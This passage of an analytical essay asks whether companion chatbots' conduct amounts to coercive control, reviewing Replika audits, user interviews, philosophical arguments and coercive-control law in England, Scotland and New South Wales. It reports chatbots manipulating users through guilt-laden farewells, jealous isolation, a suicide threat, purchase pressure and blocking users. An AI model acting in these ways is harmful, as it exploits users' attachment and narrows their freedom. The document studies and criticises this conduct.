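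A provider cannot tell from usage time alone whether someone is emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot. Suppose two people each talk to one for an hour every evening. One looks forward to it, skips it when friends visit and would be sad if the app shut down. The other has tried three times to cut down, no longer much enjoys the conversations, and won't accept a new job until the chatbot approves. To tell them apart, the provider would have to know whether each user can stop, what they have given up and whose judgement they trust, and some of that never appears in a chat log.

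A companion that seems to need its user may be even harder to stop using. De Freitas argues that leaving it means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to be in distress. He predicts that guilt appeals will work better on people who are already attached. Nobody has yet tested this experimentally, and the trial of manipulative farewells could not, because its participants had known their chatbots for only 15 minutes.

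In coercive control, much of the dependence is material. A woman may have stopped loving her husband and still be unable to leave, because he controls the bank account, the tenancy is in his name and she fears losing the children. Walby and Towers's figures on employment suggest that many victims lack the means to leave. A chatbot user who stops caring about the companion can delete it immediately and lose, at most, a subscription and some old conversations.

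The closest human comparison is with the financially independent women in Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's study, who still felt bound to abusive partners. However, those women had been mistreated, while most dependent chatbot users say the chatbot comforts them. Three of the women moved to another city, but moving would do little to help a chatbot user, who can reinstall the app anywhere.

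## Whether the patterns together amount to coercive control

Someone who reinstalls a companion every time they delete it is dependent on it, but dependence is coercive control only if somebody is controlling the user, and some writers think somebody is. Alegre (2024), in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection*, describes the boom in companion AI as "more akin to corporate coercive control" than to a cure for loneliness. Claire Boine, a law researcher, told Scientific American that companions do things she would consider abusive if a person did them.

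*Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to abuse of women, lists isolation, surveillance and imposed rules among the marks of coercive control. A chatbot's conduct fits the term only if it is repeated, is aimed at one person, exploits unequal power, narrows that person's freedom, and is attributable to someone who can answer for it. Conduct that fails any one of these conditions may still do harm, but it should not be called coercive control.

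### Several tactics and one user

The largest collection of harmful companion messages comes from an old version of one app, Replika. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded six years of public posts, ending in March 2023, from Reddit's main Replika forum. The posts and attached screenshots yielded 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers read 2,000 of these excerpts and drew up a list of 13 harmful behaviours, and GPT-4o classified the rest.

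About 29% of the excerpts contained something harmful. Of these harmful excerpts, 6.2% (1.8% of the whole collection) fell under "control", meaning that Replika behaved coercively or asserted dominance over the user. Another 3.5% (1% of the collection) fell under "manipulation", which included emotional blackmail and pressure to buy things. These figures don't measure how often Replika treated its users this way, because people choose which screenshots to post and rarely post ordinary chats.

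The examples are milder than their labels suggest. In the "control" example, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!!" In the "manipulation" example, a user had dressed the character but couldn't afford a necklace. Replika asked for one anyway, and the user promised to try to "make it work". A flirtatious partner might make the remark about work as a joke. It would be more serious if a companion made it every afternoon for a month, but a short excerpt can't show whether that happened.

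The taxonomy is now mainly of historical interest because providers have replaced the models behind these products. Newer evidence is scarce. McGlynn and colleagues searched more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Nine of the 12 relied on data from 2023 or earlier, and half concerned Replika alone.

More recent data of the same kind still would not show that several tactics acted on one user, because the tactics could have been found in different users' chats. Suppose an auditor reads the chats of 1,000 people and finds each of four tactics in 100 people's chats: guilt induction, isolation, intermittent reward and dependency building. The totals would be the same whether 100 people met all four tactics or 400 people met one each. They could also be the same if the tactics occurred independently of one another, in which case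 the expected number of people who met all four would be 1,000 × 0.1^4, or 0.1, so probably nobody did. Zhang and colleagues had fewer than four excerpts per user on average, too few to reconstruct most relationships.

Alegre's examples have this weakness too. A Character.AI chatbot told Sewell Setzer to "stay loyal" to it and to ignore romantic interest from other women. A Belgian man's chatbot seemed to compete with his wife. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose, "You're married but you love me." Alegre concludes that these chatbots try to separate users from the people they love. But the examples come from three people using three products, and Roose described a single unsettling exchange, not a relationship.

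The best evidence that these patterns occur together is still the account of a young woman in Chen and Hiniker's study whose companion threatened suicide. He also told her that she was the most important person in his life and, in her words, "kind of proposed". The imaginary gifts, the insults, the objection to her dress and the unwanted sexual remarks all came from the same character, within a relationship of three to six months. A friend who heard the same story about a human boyfriend would have good reason to worry. Her case shows that one companion can direct several of these behaviours at one user. None of the other 15 participants described the same range of behaviour, and nobody knows how many users have had an experience like hers.

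It is easier to show that the conduct is aimed at a particular person. A companion that asks a woman why she is with her boyfriend is using what she has told it, in a conversation that only she is meant to read. The provider could object that it singles nobody out because it runs the same software for millions of people, but that would be a good answer only if they all received the same jealous message.

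### The provider as the controlling party

The character has no power of its own over the user. It owns nothing and can't physically follow her, and the provider can rewrite it at any time. People who defend the comparison with coercive control therefore focus on the company that provides it. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* quotes Huntington as saying that people who feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot are "actually in a relationship with a tech company".

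In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) says that a provider has "constitutive control" over a companion because it determines how the companion responds, can change those responses without anyone's consent, and can end the companion's existence. Parents don't have this kind of control over a nanny. They can ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire somebody else. A provider can change a companion's temperament while keeping its name, face and record of past conversations. In 2023 and 2024, for example, Character.AI tightened its filters, and characters that people had talked to for months became evasive or refused subjects they had previously discussed.

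Lange compares the arrangement to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane's love. Roxane can't hold Christian to the words, since they aren't his, and speaking to him doesn't reach Cyrano. Telling her the truth would end the deception but wouldn't give her a way to hold Cyrano accountable within the romance. Similarly, a user who complains to her companion about an update is complaining to something that didn't make the update.

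Lange thinks the wrong is encouraging people to expect commitment while keeping the power to withdraw it. If a financial firm trains its advisers to win clients' trust with personal attention, and clients come to rely on them, the firm can't escape responsibility by pointing to a contract clause disclaiming any special relationship. Lange thinks a chatbot provider's terms of service are no better an excuse. Lange also thinks a user's knowledge that the companion is software doesn't excuse the provider, because the product is built to make that knowledge matter less.

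This account convincingly explains where the power lies, but it doesn't show coercive control, because an abuser also uses his power to get something from his partner. On Lange's definition, the provider controls the companion, but it doesn't follow that the provider controls the user. Lange's objection would apply equally to a companion that was always kind and urged its user to phone her sister, as long as the provider could still rewrite it.

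Some providers gain from the imbalance. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) notes that companies can put affectionate behaviour behind a paywall, so that people must pay to keep a bond they have already formed. Fraser and colleagues call the wider danger "control through intimacy". They argue that providers collect the income from emotional reliance while users, families and public services bear the costs.

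Users also have some power. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how people steer their companions, maintain them and recover them after the platform changes. This suggests that users are not helpless victims, though it also shows how much of their effort goes into undoing decisions that a company made without them.

### Whether it matters that software has no intent

A man who hides his wife's car keys wants her to stay at home. Nobody has shown that a companion chatbot's model has such an aim, and McGlynn and colleagues think that asking what a chatbot intended or knew does not fit how it works. If coercive control requires a wish to dominate, the chatbot's behaviour does not seem to qualify.

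One reply is to judge by results. The women in Duluth said their partners ended up with power and control, whether or not the men had intended this. Lange also thinks a provider can wrong its users without malice, and without ever releasing an update that hurts them. Fraser and colleagues treat the harm as a predictable outcome of the market.

A test based on results alone would be too broad, however, because a friend who emigrates may leave someone lonely and miserable without controlling them. A better test is whether the provider knew what its product was doing and let it continue. McGlynn and colleagues reproduce complaints about Replika's sexual messages, including one from a user who wrote, "I have already reported it and it still is happening." The provider may not have intended the first message, but once enough users have reported the same behaviour, leaving it in place is a decision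 made by people, even though software wrote the messages.

A harassment case against British Gas is a precedent of sorts. The company sent a former customer a series of threatening letters, apparently because of a computer fault, and the Court of Appeal held that it could be liable. The letters could count as the company's conduct even if no employee bore her a grudge. A company's knowledge is harder to establish when a companion's behaviour is subtler, because users are less likely to report a companion that sulks than one that sends them sexual messages, and they may never complain about flattery.

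### Possessive characters that users write or request

Many possessive companion chatbots behave as somebody asked them to. Zhang and colleagues try to separate the cases by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. They call the chatbot a perpetrator if it starts the behaviour and carries it out, and an instigator if it starts the behaviour by encouraging the user. If the user starts the behaviour, the chatbot is a facilitator when it actively helps and an enabler when it approves or fails to object.

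This works well for insults and drug use, but badly for romance. A woman might write "jealous" into her character's instructions in January and get an accusing message in June, on the day of her father's funeral. The message follows from her instruction, but she did not ask for it that day and may have forgotten what she wrote. Some Replika users also tried to provoke the app. One popular challenge on the forum was to hand the character a virtual weapon and see what it did.

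Lange replies that users configure companions only within limits the provider sets and can change. That is true, but it doesn't mean the provider controls everyone who enjoys a jealous character, any more than a publisher controls the readers of its gothic novels. A user who asks for jealousy and gets it has received what she wanted, so it is more useful to ask whether she can make it stop.

A user often can't end the behaviour by objecting to it. Another woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion that she disliked how he turned every subject to sex. They argued, "but he couldn't change". Namvarpour and colleagues found similar accounts in teenagers' posts, in which stated boundaries did not reliably end the behaviour. McGlynn and colleagues examined what OpenAI and Replika publish about their safeguards and found no mechanism in either for recognising that a user has withdrawn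 consent or become uncomfortable. The fact that a user asked for the persona is therefore a good answer only until she objects.

Some characters are written by strangers and shared as "character cards", small files that contain a persona's personality and style of speech. A card written on one site can run on another company's service. McGlynn and colleagues point out that this divides responsibility among the writer, the distributor, the developer of the model and the platform. A platform that offers the character to the public still chooses what to host. But if someone downloads a card and runs it with a free model on a home computer, there may be no provider in the relationship. The messages could be just as cruel, but nobody would be in a position to exert control through them.

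### Fear, money and the delete button

*Same violence, different answer* opens with a woman whose partner insists on tracking her through her phone. She has stopped resisting and asks an AI assistant to write him a letter apologising for refusing, taking the blame and promising to leave the tracking on. A partner who demands such a letter can make her life worse if she doesn't write it. When the Character.AI companion told its user to change her dress, she could have worn it to the party anyway, and the character could only have sent another message.

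The comparison with coercive control is weakest on practical power over the victim. A man who never hits his wife may still hold the bank cards or threaten a custody case, and a chatbot can do neither. It can only withdraw its company, as the AI boyfriend on BIMOBIMO did when it blocked its user during quarrels. That may hurt badly if the companion is her main source of comfort, but it does not affect her income, home or children.

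Companion chatbots partly match the surveillance found in coercive control. Some Replika users felt watched because the chatbot mentioned nicknames, clothes or routines they had never told it about, though a lucky guess by the language model could give the same impression. The provider does keep a record of what users confide, and Huntington warns that companies sell such information. But a controlling husband checks his wife's phone so that he can question her about what he finds. No study so far shows a companion using the provider's records in that way, beyond bringing up things the user has told it.

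The suicide threat frightened the young woman who received it, but this is evidence of one frightening experience, not of months spent adjusting her behaviour to avoid another. The woman who relabelled her boyfriend as a "best friend" did adjust what she said, but she did so to placate a companion she found irritating.

Some users find it hard to quit, which bears on the obvious remaining objection that a user can delete the app. A 20-year-old man in Chen and Hiniker's study decided to leave the companion app Kindroid but could not stick to his decision. "I was like, oh god, I need to get back on Kindroid," he said. His companion claimed that its family had also hated its autism, and he thought this sympathy was worth the $40 he paid. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that when Character.AI restricted access for minors, young users wrote in panic about losing "the only 'person' who listens".

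These losses are painful, but so is giving up a friend, a religion or a home town. An abuser adds to the pain of parting by threatening his partner or following her to her new address. A provider adds to it much less, when its characters plead with users to stay or when it keeps sending notifications to someone who has left. McGlynn and colleagues note that chatbots are most manipulative when users leave, and say that this "mirrors" the fact that women face the greatest risk of homicide when they leave an abusive partner, but the two have only their timing in common. *The Law of Attachment* suggests that regulators ask whether a system's design makes it possible to leave, which is a fairer test than whether leaving hurts.

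McGlynn and colleagues also write that chatbots have been shown to cause isolation, anxiety and depression through coercive control. The research does not support so strong a claim. Trials that assigned people to use companions or warm chatbots found little or no average effect on their social health after three or four weeks, and the lawsuits contain only allegations. Fraser and colleagues more cautiously note that even the word "dependency" is disputed, because people don't normally use it for similar bonds between humans. They still think the rare, extreme cases justify regulation.

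### A theory about men and women

Stark's 2007 book, subtitled *How Men Entrap Women in Personal Life*, explains coercive control partly by women's unequal position in society. That inequality gives a man's rules about housework, money or dress a force that a woman's rules for him would usually lack. Companion chatbots do not fit this explanation neatly. McGlynn and colleagues say that most users of companion apps are men, and Huntington cites an estimate that about 60% are. Many of the manipulative messages must therefore come from female characters and go to men.

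McGlynn and colleagues reply that the gendering lies in the roles, because female characters are attentive, sexually available and always there, whoever the user is. This is a reasonable complaint about stereotypes, but it does little to support the comparison with coercive control. A man whose companion is always available may learn to expect the same of women, which would harm them, but this doesn't show that the companion dominates him.

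The possessive cases are somewhat different. All four people in Chen and Hiniker's study who described jealous, accusing or insulting companions were women, and their companions were male characters. Four people are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the models have learned a familiar idea of how a passionate man behaves, and that some women experience this behavior from a chatbot much as others do from a boyfriend.

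Men can also be victims of coercive control by a partner, so the user's sex doesn't determine whether a chatbot's behaviour qualifies. But if the relevant inequality is between a company and its customers, Stark's account of why men control women no longer explains the behaviour. His method of judging the whole pattern instead of each act can be applied to chatbots without that account.

### What the label might cost human victims

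Victims of coercive control already struggle to persuade the police, and sometimes themselves, that anything serious is happening. If the term also comes to cover an app that tries to delay a user's goodbye, people may take it less seriously when a woman uses it about her husband. No study appears to have tested this concern, but it has some basis. McGlynn and colleagues list "You're leaving already?" as an example of chatbot-driven coercive control, without evidence that any user received the message more than once.

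They are uneasy about part of the comparison because they doubt that a relationship with a chatbot can, or should, be called personal or intimate. Huntington disagrees, arguing that it counts as a relationship because it feels like one to the user, even though only the user can be hurt. Both views can be right for different purposes, since a user's attachment is a good reason to protect her from exploitation even though it is a poor reason to treat a software company as her partner.

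Calling the chatbots' behaviour coercive control might help young people recognise such control in their relationships, but a more exact description could teach them as much. McGlynn and colleagues point out that young people already find coercive control hard to recognise, and they fear that companion chatbots will make it seem normal. A girl who has learned from a chatbot that jealousy proves love may be slower to notice when a boyfriend is controlling. If she is told "It tried to make you feel guilty for going out", she can learn what to look for without having to believe that an app has done to her what a violent husband does to his wife.

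For now, "coercive control" loosely describes a few individual histories, but it describes companion chatbots in general poorly. The table shows where the resemblance holds.

| Feature of coercive control | In companion chatbots | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated conduct towards one person | Partial | A few users describe it, but its frequency is unknown |
| Several tactics on the same person | Partial | One detailed account and some thinner ones |
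| Unequal power | Present | The provider holds it, not the character |
| Guilt induction | Present | Audits and interviews both record it |
| Isolation | Partial | Jealous messages occur, but lasting loss of ties is unproven |
| Intermittent reward | Unknown | No study has tracked one character's affection over time |
| Dependence | Partial | It is emotional, not material |
| Rules for daily life | Partial | Characters give orders they cannot enforce |
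| Surveillance | Partial | Providers keep records, but characters cannot follow users |
| Physical violence | Absent | It occurs only in role-play |
| Control of money, home or children | Absent | The provider can only charge for its service |
| Sustained fear | Unknown | Evidence is limited to isolated accounts of fright |
| Barriers to leaving | Partial | Attachment and pleading make it harder, but deletion works |
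| Intent to dominate | Unknown | Little is known about what providers intended |
| Lasting loss of freedom | Unknown | No study has measured it |

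## How coercive control offences work and why they miss chatbots

The prosecution must prove every element of a coercive control offence beyond reasonable doubt, so it isn't enough to show that a chatbot resembles an abusive partner in several ways. Legislators wrote these offences for couples and families. Some elements fit a companion chatbot quite well, but others depend on a relationship between two people or on what one of them was thinking.

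### The offence in England and Wales

Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, a person commits an offence by repeatedly or continuously behaving towards someone in a controlling or coercive way. The offence applies only if the two are "personally connected" at the time, the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim, and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine, or both.

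Section 76 doesn't define "controlling" or "coercive" and sets no minimum number of acts. *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, a short guide to the offence, describes control as making someone subordinate or isolated, exploiting their resources or regulating their daily behaviour. It describes coercion as a pattern of assaults, threats, humiliation or intimidation that harms, punishes or frightens. The guide calls the pattern "purposeful", but section 76 requires no purpose. A man who constantly checks his wife's phone out of anxiety, with no wish to dominate her, can still commit the offence if the other elements are present.

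People are personally connected if they are relatives, if they are or have been married, engaged or in a civil partnership, or if they have been parents to the same child. The remaining category is an "intimate personal relationship with each other", past or present. Parliament has already widened this element once. The *Serious Crime Act 2015* originally covered relatives and former partners only if they lived together, so it did not cover a man who moved out and kept controlling his ex-wife. *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* (Odysseos, 2023) dates the change to 5 April 2023.

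Prosecutors can prove a serious effect by showing either that the victim feared, on at least two occasions, that someone would use violence against her, or that the behaviour caused her serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted her usual daily activities. Under the second route, a court can convict a man who has never hit or threatened anyone. According to McGlynn and colleagues, government guidance's examples of such effects include changes in how the victim socialises, social isolation, and anxiety or depression.

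A defendant "ought to know" whatever a reasonable person with the same information would know. If a man's wife has stopped eating with the family and cries when he asks for receipts, he can't avoid liability by saying he noticed nothing wrong.

He does have a defence if he believed he was acting in her best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. Suppose his wife has dementia and has twice given her savings to telephone fraudsters, so he keeps her bank cards and answers her calls. He needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. If he also stops her sister from visiting, his sincere belief won't be enough, because that would be hard to call reasonable. The defence is not available for behaviour that makes the victim fear violence. Parents and others responsible for a child under 16 can't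 commit the offence against that child.

### Likely harm in Scotland, intent in New South Wales

Section 76 depends on what happened to the victim, while the *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018* depends more on what the behaviour was likely to do. Under the Act, behaviour towards a partner or former partner is abusive if it is violent, threatening or intimidating. It is also abusive if its purpose or likely effect is to make the victim dependent or subordinate, isolate her from sources of support, control or monitor her daily activities, restrict her freedom of action, or frighten, humiliate, degrade or punish her.

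The prosecution must then show that a reasonable person would think the whole course of behaviour likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and that the accused intended such harm or was reckless about it. A man who belittles his partner every day may say he never meant to hurt her, but a court can still find that he was reckless.

In Scotland, the prosecution need not prove that the victim suffered harm or became isolated or dependent. She therefore does not have to show in court how badly she coped, and the accused is not acquitted because she was resilient. Two occasions are enough for a course of behaviour. Behaviour includes deliberately failing to communicate, so a court can count a husband's silence if he stops speaking to his wife each time she sees her sister.

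New South Wales' *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022* shares the Scottish approach to harm but has a stricter mental element. The accused must intend the course of conduct to coerce or control the other person, and recklessness is not enough. The offence took effect on 1 July 2024 and applies only to conduct from that date, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners*, a guide for judges.

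| | England and Wales | Scotland | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Partners, former partners, relatives, co-parents | Partners and former partners | Partners and former partners |
| Conduct | Repeated or continuous | At least two occasions | Repeated or continuous |
| State of mind | Knew, or ought to have known, of the serious effect | Intended harm or was reckless | Intended to coerce or control |
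| Harm | Must have happened | Likely harm is enough | Likely fear or disruption is enough |
| Defence | Belief in the victim's best interests, and reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 14 years | 7 years |

Ireland's offence, in force since 2019, covers people who act "knowingly and persistently" and requires that their behaviour actually has a serious effect. Queensland's, which took effect in May 2025, requires intent but extends beyond couples to relatives and unpaid carers. In California, coercive control is a ground for a civil restraining order. The state's definition covers a pattern of behaviour that unreasonably interferes with a person's free will and liberty "in purpose or effect", so a judge can act without finding that anyone meant to dominate. The law still applies only within domestic relationships.

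### How prosecutors prove a pattern

New South Wales law sets out most clearly how to charge a course of conduct. The prosecution must describe the kinds of behaviour involved and state the period over which they took place. It does not have to describe each incident in the detail that a separate charge would require.

The husband from the beginning wanted a text whenever his wife arrived somewhere and later controlled her money. A prosecutor might allege that between March 2025 and February 2026 he monitored her movements, restricted her spending and cut her off from her sister. The evidence could include his messages, bank records and the sister's testimony. The wife may be sure that he took her cards in the spring but not know which week. The jury can convict if it is sure there was a course of abusive conduct, even if it isn't sure of the details of any one incident. It must also assess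 the behaviours as a whole, so the defence can't win just by explaining them one at a time.

This partly answers Walby and Towers, who asked how anyone could establish a course of conduct without first identifying the events in it. The events remain the evidence, but the prosecution doesn't have to prove each one as if it were a separate crime. This puts defendants at a disadvantage. A man can answer an accusation about 4 May by showing that he was abroad, but an accusation that he made his wife account for her spending all year is much harder to answer.

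In Scotland, if the evidence doesn't establish domestic abuse, the court can instead convict the accused of stalking or of threatening or abusive behaviour, provided the facts amount to either offence.

Convictions for coercive control understate how much of it comes before the courts, because prosecutors may charge an abuser with assault or criminal damage instead. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Implementation of the Judicial Finding of Domestic Abuse* (2026) explains that since 5 October 2026, judges in England and Wales who think an offence involved domestic abuse have had to say so in open court when passing sentence. The court then records a marker, which police, probation and prison staff should be able to see. A marker on an earlier conviction could help officers connect a new complaint with the previous one, which the officers in Hester's research failed to do. However, many complaints never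 lead to a conviction and so produce no marker.

The judge's finding covers more than coercive control, and QEB Hollis Whiteman point out that domestic abuse can consist of a single incident. If the statistics combine all such findings, one assault could look the same as years of domination. Another reform, domestic abuse protection notices and orders, allows police and courts to restrict an abuser without a conviction. The Home Office's *Strongest ever protections for domestic abuse victims rolled out* (2026) announced that these would extend across England and Wales from 25 November 2026. Both reforms use the same idea of personal connection as section 76, and neither was a response to chatbots.

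### Vague boundaries, hard proof and mistaken victims

The obvious criticism of these offences is that their boundaries are unclear. Partners in ordinary relationships also ask each other to spend less, come home earlier or see less of a friend. In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, Huntington says that deciding what counts as emotional abuse is subjective and raises questions of protected speech. Few American states let adults take legal action over emotional abuse. Requiring serious effect, likely harm or intent keeps many ordinary quarrels out of court, but each requirement is another thing the prosecution must prove.

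Intent is especially hard to prove because a controlling man can usually offer a kinder explanation. He can say that he asked for receipts because money was tight, or that he tracked her phone because she drives at night. Legislators in New South Wales evidently saw the problem and ordered three reviews of the offence. The reviews must consider whether to extend it to recklessness and whether police are laying charges over non-physical abuse. They must also report the number of prosecutions and convictions and how long cases take. The first review was due in mid-2026, two years after the offence began.

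Police may also mistake the victim for the abuser. A woman who has lived under someone's rules for years may shout at him, hide his keys or read his messages to find out what he is planning. If he is calm when the police arrive and has kept screenshots of everything she has sent him, he can accuse her of more under a law about patterns of behaviour than under a law about assaults. The New South Wales reviews must examine this problem, along with the offence's effect on Aboriginal, culturally and linguistically diverse, and LGBTQI+ people. This risk is a serious argument against relying on a criminal offence, even for those who accept the concept of coercive control.

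Mistaking the victim for the abuser should be less of a problem with chatbots, since a character can't be the victim of its user. But the user's angry replies could still mislead someone who read only part of the record, and a provider could quote them as proof that the user had started the quarrel or wanted a stormy relationship.

### Section 76 applied to a companion chatbot

McGlynn and colleagues describe their attempt to apply existing law to chatbots as fitting "square pegs into round holes". Their first difficulty is finding a defendant. If a stalker uses a chatbot to plan his crimes, the stalker is the principal offender, and the provider might be liable for assisting him. When the chatbot itself produces the abuse, there is no human principal for the provider to assist, and the software is not a legal person, so the provider would have to be the principal offender.

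English law doesn't exclude companies from the offence at the outset, because "a person" in a criminal statute normally includes a company. But the New South Wales offence applies to an "adult", which the Act defines as an individual aged 18 or over, so a company can't commit it directly.

The behaviour is the easiest element to match. Huntington says that the conduct of one companion, called "Possessive Boyfriend", lines up "one for one" with the warning signs published by America's National Domestic Violence Hotline. But a persona's name and style don't establish what it has done to a particular user. The prosecution would need that user's history to show repeated attempts to control her, not just repeated affection. The provider's logs could supply an almost complete record of what the character wrote, which few prosecutors of human partners have.

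McGlynn and colleagues think that the effects of chatbots can fit section 76 too, but the individual cases fit less well than they suggest. The young woman whose companion chatbot threatened suicide was frightened, but the first route covers only fear of violence against the victim. She would have to use the second route and show serious distress that disrupted her daily life. Her fear of starting another relationship with an AI might not be enough.

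The Replika user who stopped joining her friends' calls presents the reverse problem. Her daily life changed, but her account doesn't describe the serious alarm or distress that section 76 also requires. A contented user could lose touch with nearly all her friends without suffering a "serious effect" under that section. The Scottish list describes the Replika user's situation better because it includes dependence and isolation. Scottish prosecutors would still have to show that the companion's behaviour was likely to cause psychological harm, which includes but isn't limited to fear, alarm and distress.

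The messages that ChatGPT allegedly sent Adam Raine are closer to the behaviour these offences cover. But section 76 requires that the controlling behaviour itself cause the serious effect. OpenAI says his suicidal thoughts came first, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the messages added to them. Under the Scottish test, the prosecutor would instead have to prove that such messages were likely to harm a boy in his condition, which is much easier.

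Section 76 misses chatbots because it requires a personal connection. A chatbot and its user are not relatives, spouses or parents of the same child, so they could qualify only through an "intimate personal relationship". McGlynn and colleagues have doubts about describing the bond this way. The wording supports those doubts because two people must have the relationship "with each other", and the character is not a person in law.

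Huntington's view that the user is really in a relationship with a tech company identifies a legal person who can stand trial, but it doesn't establish the connection the offence requires. The company's relationship with its customer is commercial, and its staff may not know she exists. If a male employee had secretly written the character's messages himself and courted her for a year, a court could plausibly find an intimate relationship between them. When software writes the messages, there is no human being with whom she could have that relationship.

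Parliament could add users and providers to the list of connected people, as it added former partners who live apart. But the other categories all describe people who share a private life, so adding a company and its customers would turn a domestic abuse offence into a law about commercial conduct. It would then be hard to explain why the list should include chatbot providers but not casinos.

The mental element is less of an obstacle than McGlynn and colleagues suggest. If the provider is the defendant, its own knowledge matters, not the chatbot's, and section 76 doesn't require intent. The test would be what a reasonable person with the provider's information would have realised. A provider that had received ten complaints from the same user about a threatening character would struggle to deny that it ought to have known. It is less clear whether a company "possesses" information in millions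 of chat logs that no employee has read. If it doesn't, a provider might avoid liability by not reading them.

A provider would be harder to convict under laws that require more proof of fault. In Scotland, a prosecutor would need to show that the provider was at least reckless about psychological harm. In New South Wales, the prosecutor would need to prove intent to control, which would be harder still because a provider that wants to keep subscribers does not clearly want to coerce them. Even a memo instructing designers to make characters "harder to leave" could be read as a request to make them more entertaining.

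The best-interests defence is also hard to apply to a chatbot. A character that keeps telling its user to take her medication has no belief about her interests for a court to examine. The provider might have one, but probably about users in general. A belief that companionship is good for lonely people wouldn't show that a particular jealous message was meant to help the woman who received it.

### The new rule on senior managers

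McGlynn and colleagues accurately described the law on corporate crime as of 9 March 2026, but it has since changed. At that time, to convict a company of this kind of crime, a prosecutor generally had to show that someone who was its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. In practice, that meant a member of the board. In a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), the government concedes that the rule was harder on small firms, where one or two directors oversee everything, than on large ones that spread responsibility widely.

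Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced this test on 29 June 2026. A company now commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation. Job titles don't matter, so the head of product at a companion app could well qualify without sitting on the board.

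The company need not have given the manager permission to break the law. The conduct only has to fall within the kind of work the manager had authority to do, as when a finance director lies about the accounts. Having good procedures for preventing crime is not a defence, and the company may be guilty even if it gained nothing.

This is a large change, but it does not make providers liable under section 76. Section 250 makes a company guilty only if a senior manager has committed the offence, which means satisfying every element of it. The head of product, for example, would have to be personally connected to the user whom the chatbot was controlling, and the two have probably never heard of each other.

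The new rule also does not allow prosecutors to combine several people's actions into one offence. Suppose one manager approves training that rewards long conversations, a second approves messages to users who have been away, and a third reads complaints that characters are becoming possessive. Together they may have produced a product that wears people down, but unless one of them has committed an offence, the prosecution has nothing to attribute to the company. McGlynn and colleagues had complained that the old doctrine let companies escape liability when harm came from a bad culture or policy, and that complaint still largely applies after the reform.

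Vicarious liability, which holds one person responsible for another's act, doesn't extend these offences to chatbot companies. Criminal courts allow it only in exceptional cases, such as when a shop owner is liable for an employee's act. McGlynn and colleagues identify two possible routes. The first applies when a person has delegated a legal duty to someone else, but a company can't delegate to a chatbot in this sense. The second treats one person's act as another's, and would first require proof that the chatbot had committed the crime. They also think the wording of the relevant offences suggests that Parliament meant liability to be personal.

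Section 250 could matter more for criminal harassment, which doesn't require the parties to be connected. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) includes harassment among the offences for which a company might now be liable, though it focuses on managers who harass people themselves. A prosecutor could go further and argue that a manager who read a user's complaints, understood them and ordered the messages to continue was harassing her through software. No court has ruled on this argument. It would be weakest if the manager had seen only aggregate figures and knew nothing about any particular user.

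A provider's location would complicate a prosecution but not necessarily prevent it. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that the rule covers some companies from outside the UK. Osborne Clarke describe a narrow exception that applies only if all the conduct took place abroad and the company would not have been guilty had it done the same things itself. If a manager in California approves a character that then sends messages to a woman in Leeds, lawyers could argue at length about where the conduct happened.

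Prosecutors have also shown little eagerness to use this kind of rule. A similar rule on senior managers had applied to fraud, bribery and other economic crimes since December 2023, and by July 2026 nobody had brought a case under it. Prosecutors can often settle economic cases through deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company accepts penalties and conditions to avoid a trial. Parliament did not extend these agreements to the newly covered offences, so prosecutors will usually have to choose between a full prosecution and none. Many would choose not to prosecute a large technology company on an untested theory about software.

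### What a regulatory rule could borrow

New South Wales's instruction to consider all the behaviour together is the most useful part of these laws. A regulator could apply it to a chatbot without deciding whether the user was in an intimate relationship. The rule on details would also work well for chatbots. A regulator could allege that a character repeatedly punished a user for seeing friends between two dates, and use the logs to prove the course of conduct without treating every message as a separate breach.

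Scotland's list of effects gives the rule definite criteria. A chatbot can attempt to make a person dependent, isolate her from support and regulate her daily life, all through text. The Scottish approach to proof would also let a regulator intervene before a user had lost her friends or become ill. The regulator would need to show more than warmth, because any good companion makes its user somewhat dependent if the term is read loosely.

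The "ought to know" test could also apply to chatbot providers if the rule required them to check how their chatbots affect users. In a marriage, the offender usually sees the effect of his behaviour, but a provider can avoid finding out. A test based only on the information the provider has would reward it for doing so.

The intimate relationship, the intention to control, the sincere belief that one is acting in the victim's interests and the threat of prison all require a human defendant. The defence of reasonableness does not, because a provider could show, for example, that its chatbot had repeatedly urged a user to stay in the conversation because she had said she was about to hurt herself. McGlynn and colleagues would keep the criminal law but base it on the provider's conduct, by creating an offence of dangerously deploying a chatbot.

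The Scottish test would need one substantial change because it depends on whether behaviour is likely to harm a particular partner. That makes sense when the accused has only one partner. Suppose, though, that a provider gives the same possessive character to two million people, and it seriously harms one in a thousand, or about 2,000 people. Harm to any given user is very unlikely, so the provider could truthfully say in each case that no reasonable person would have expected it.

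## What chatbot, consumer and liability law already covers

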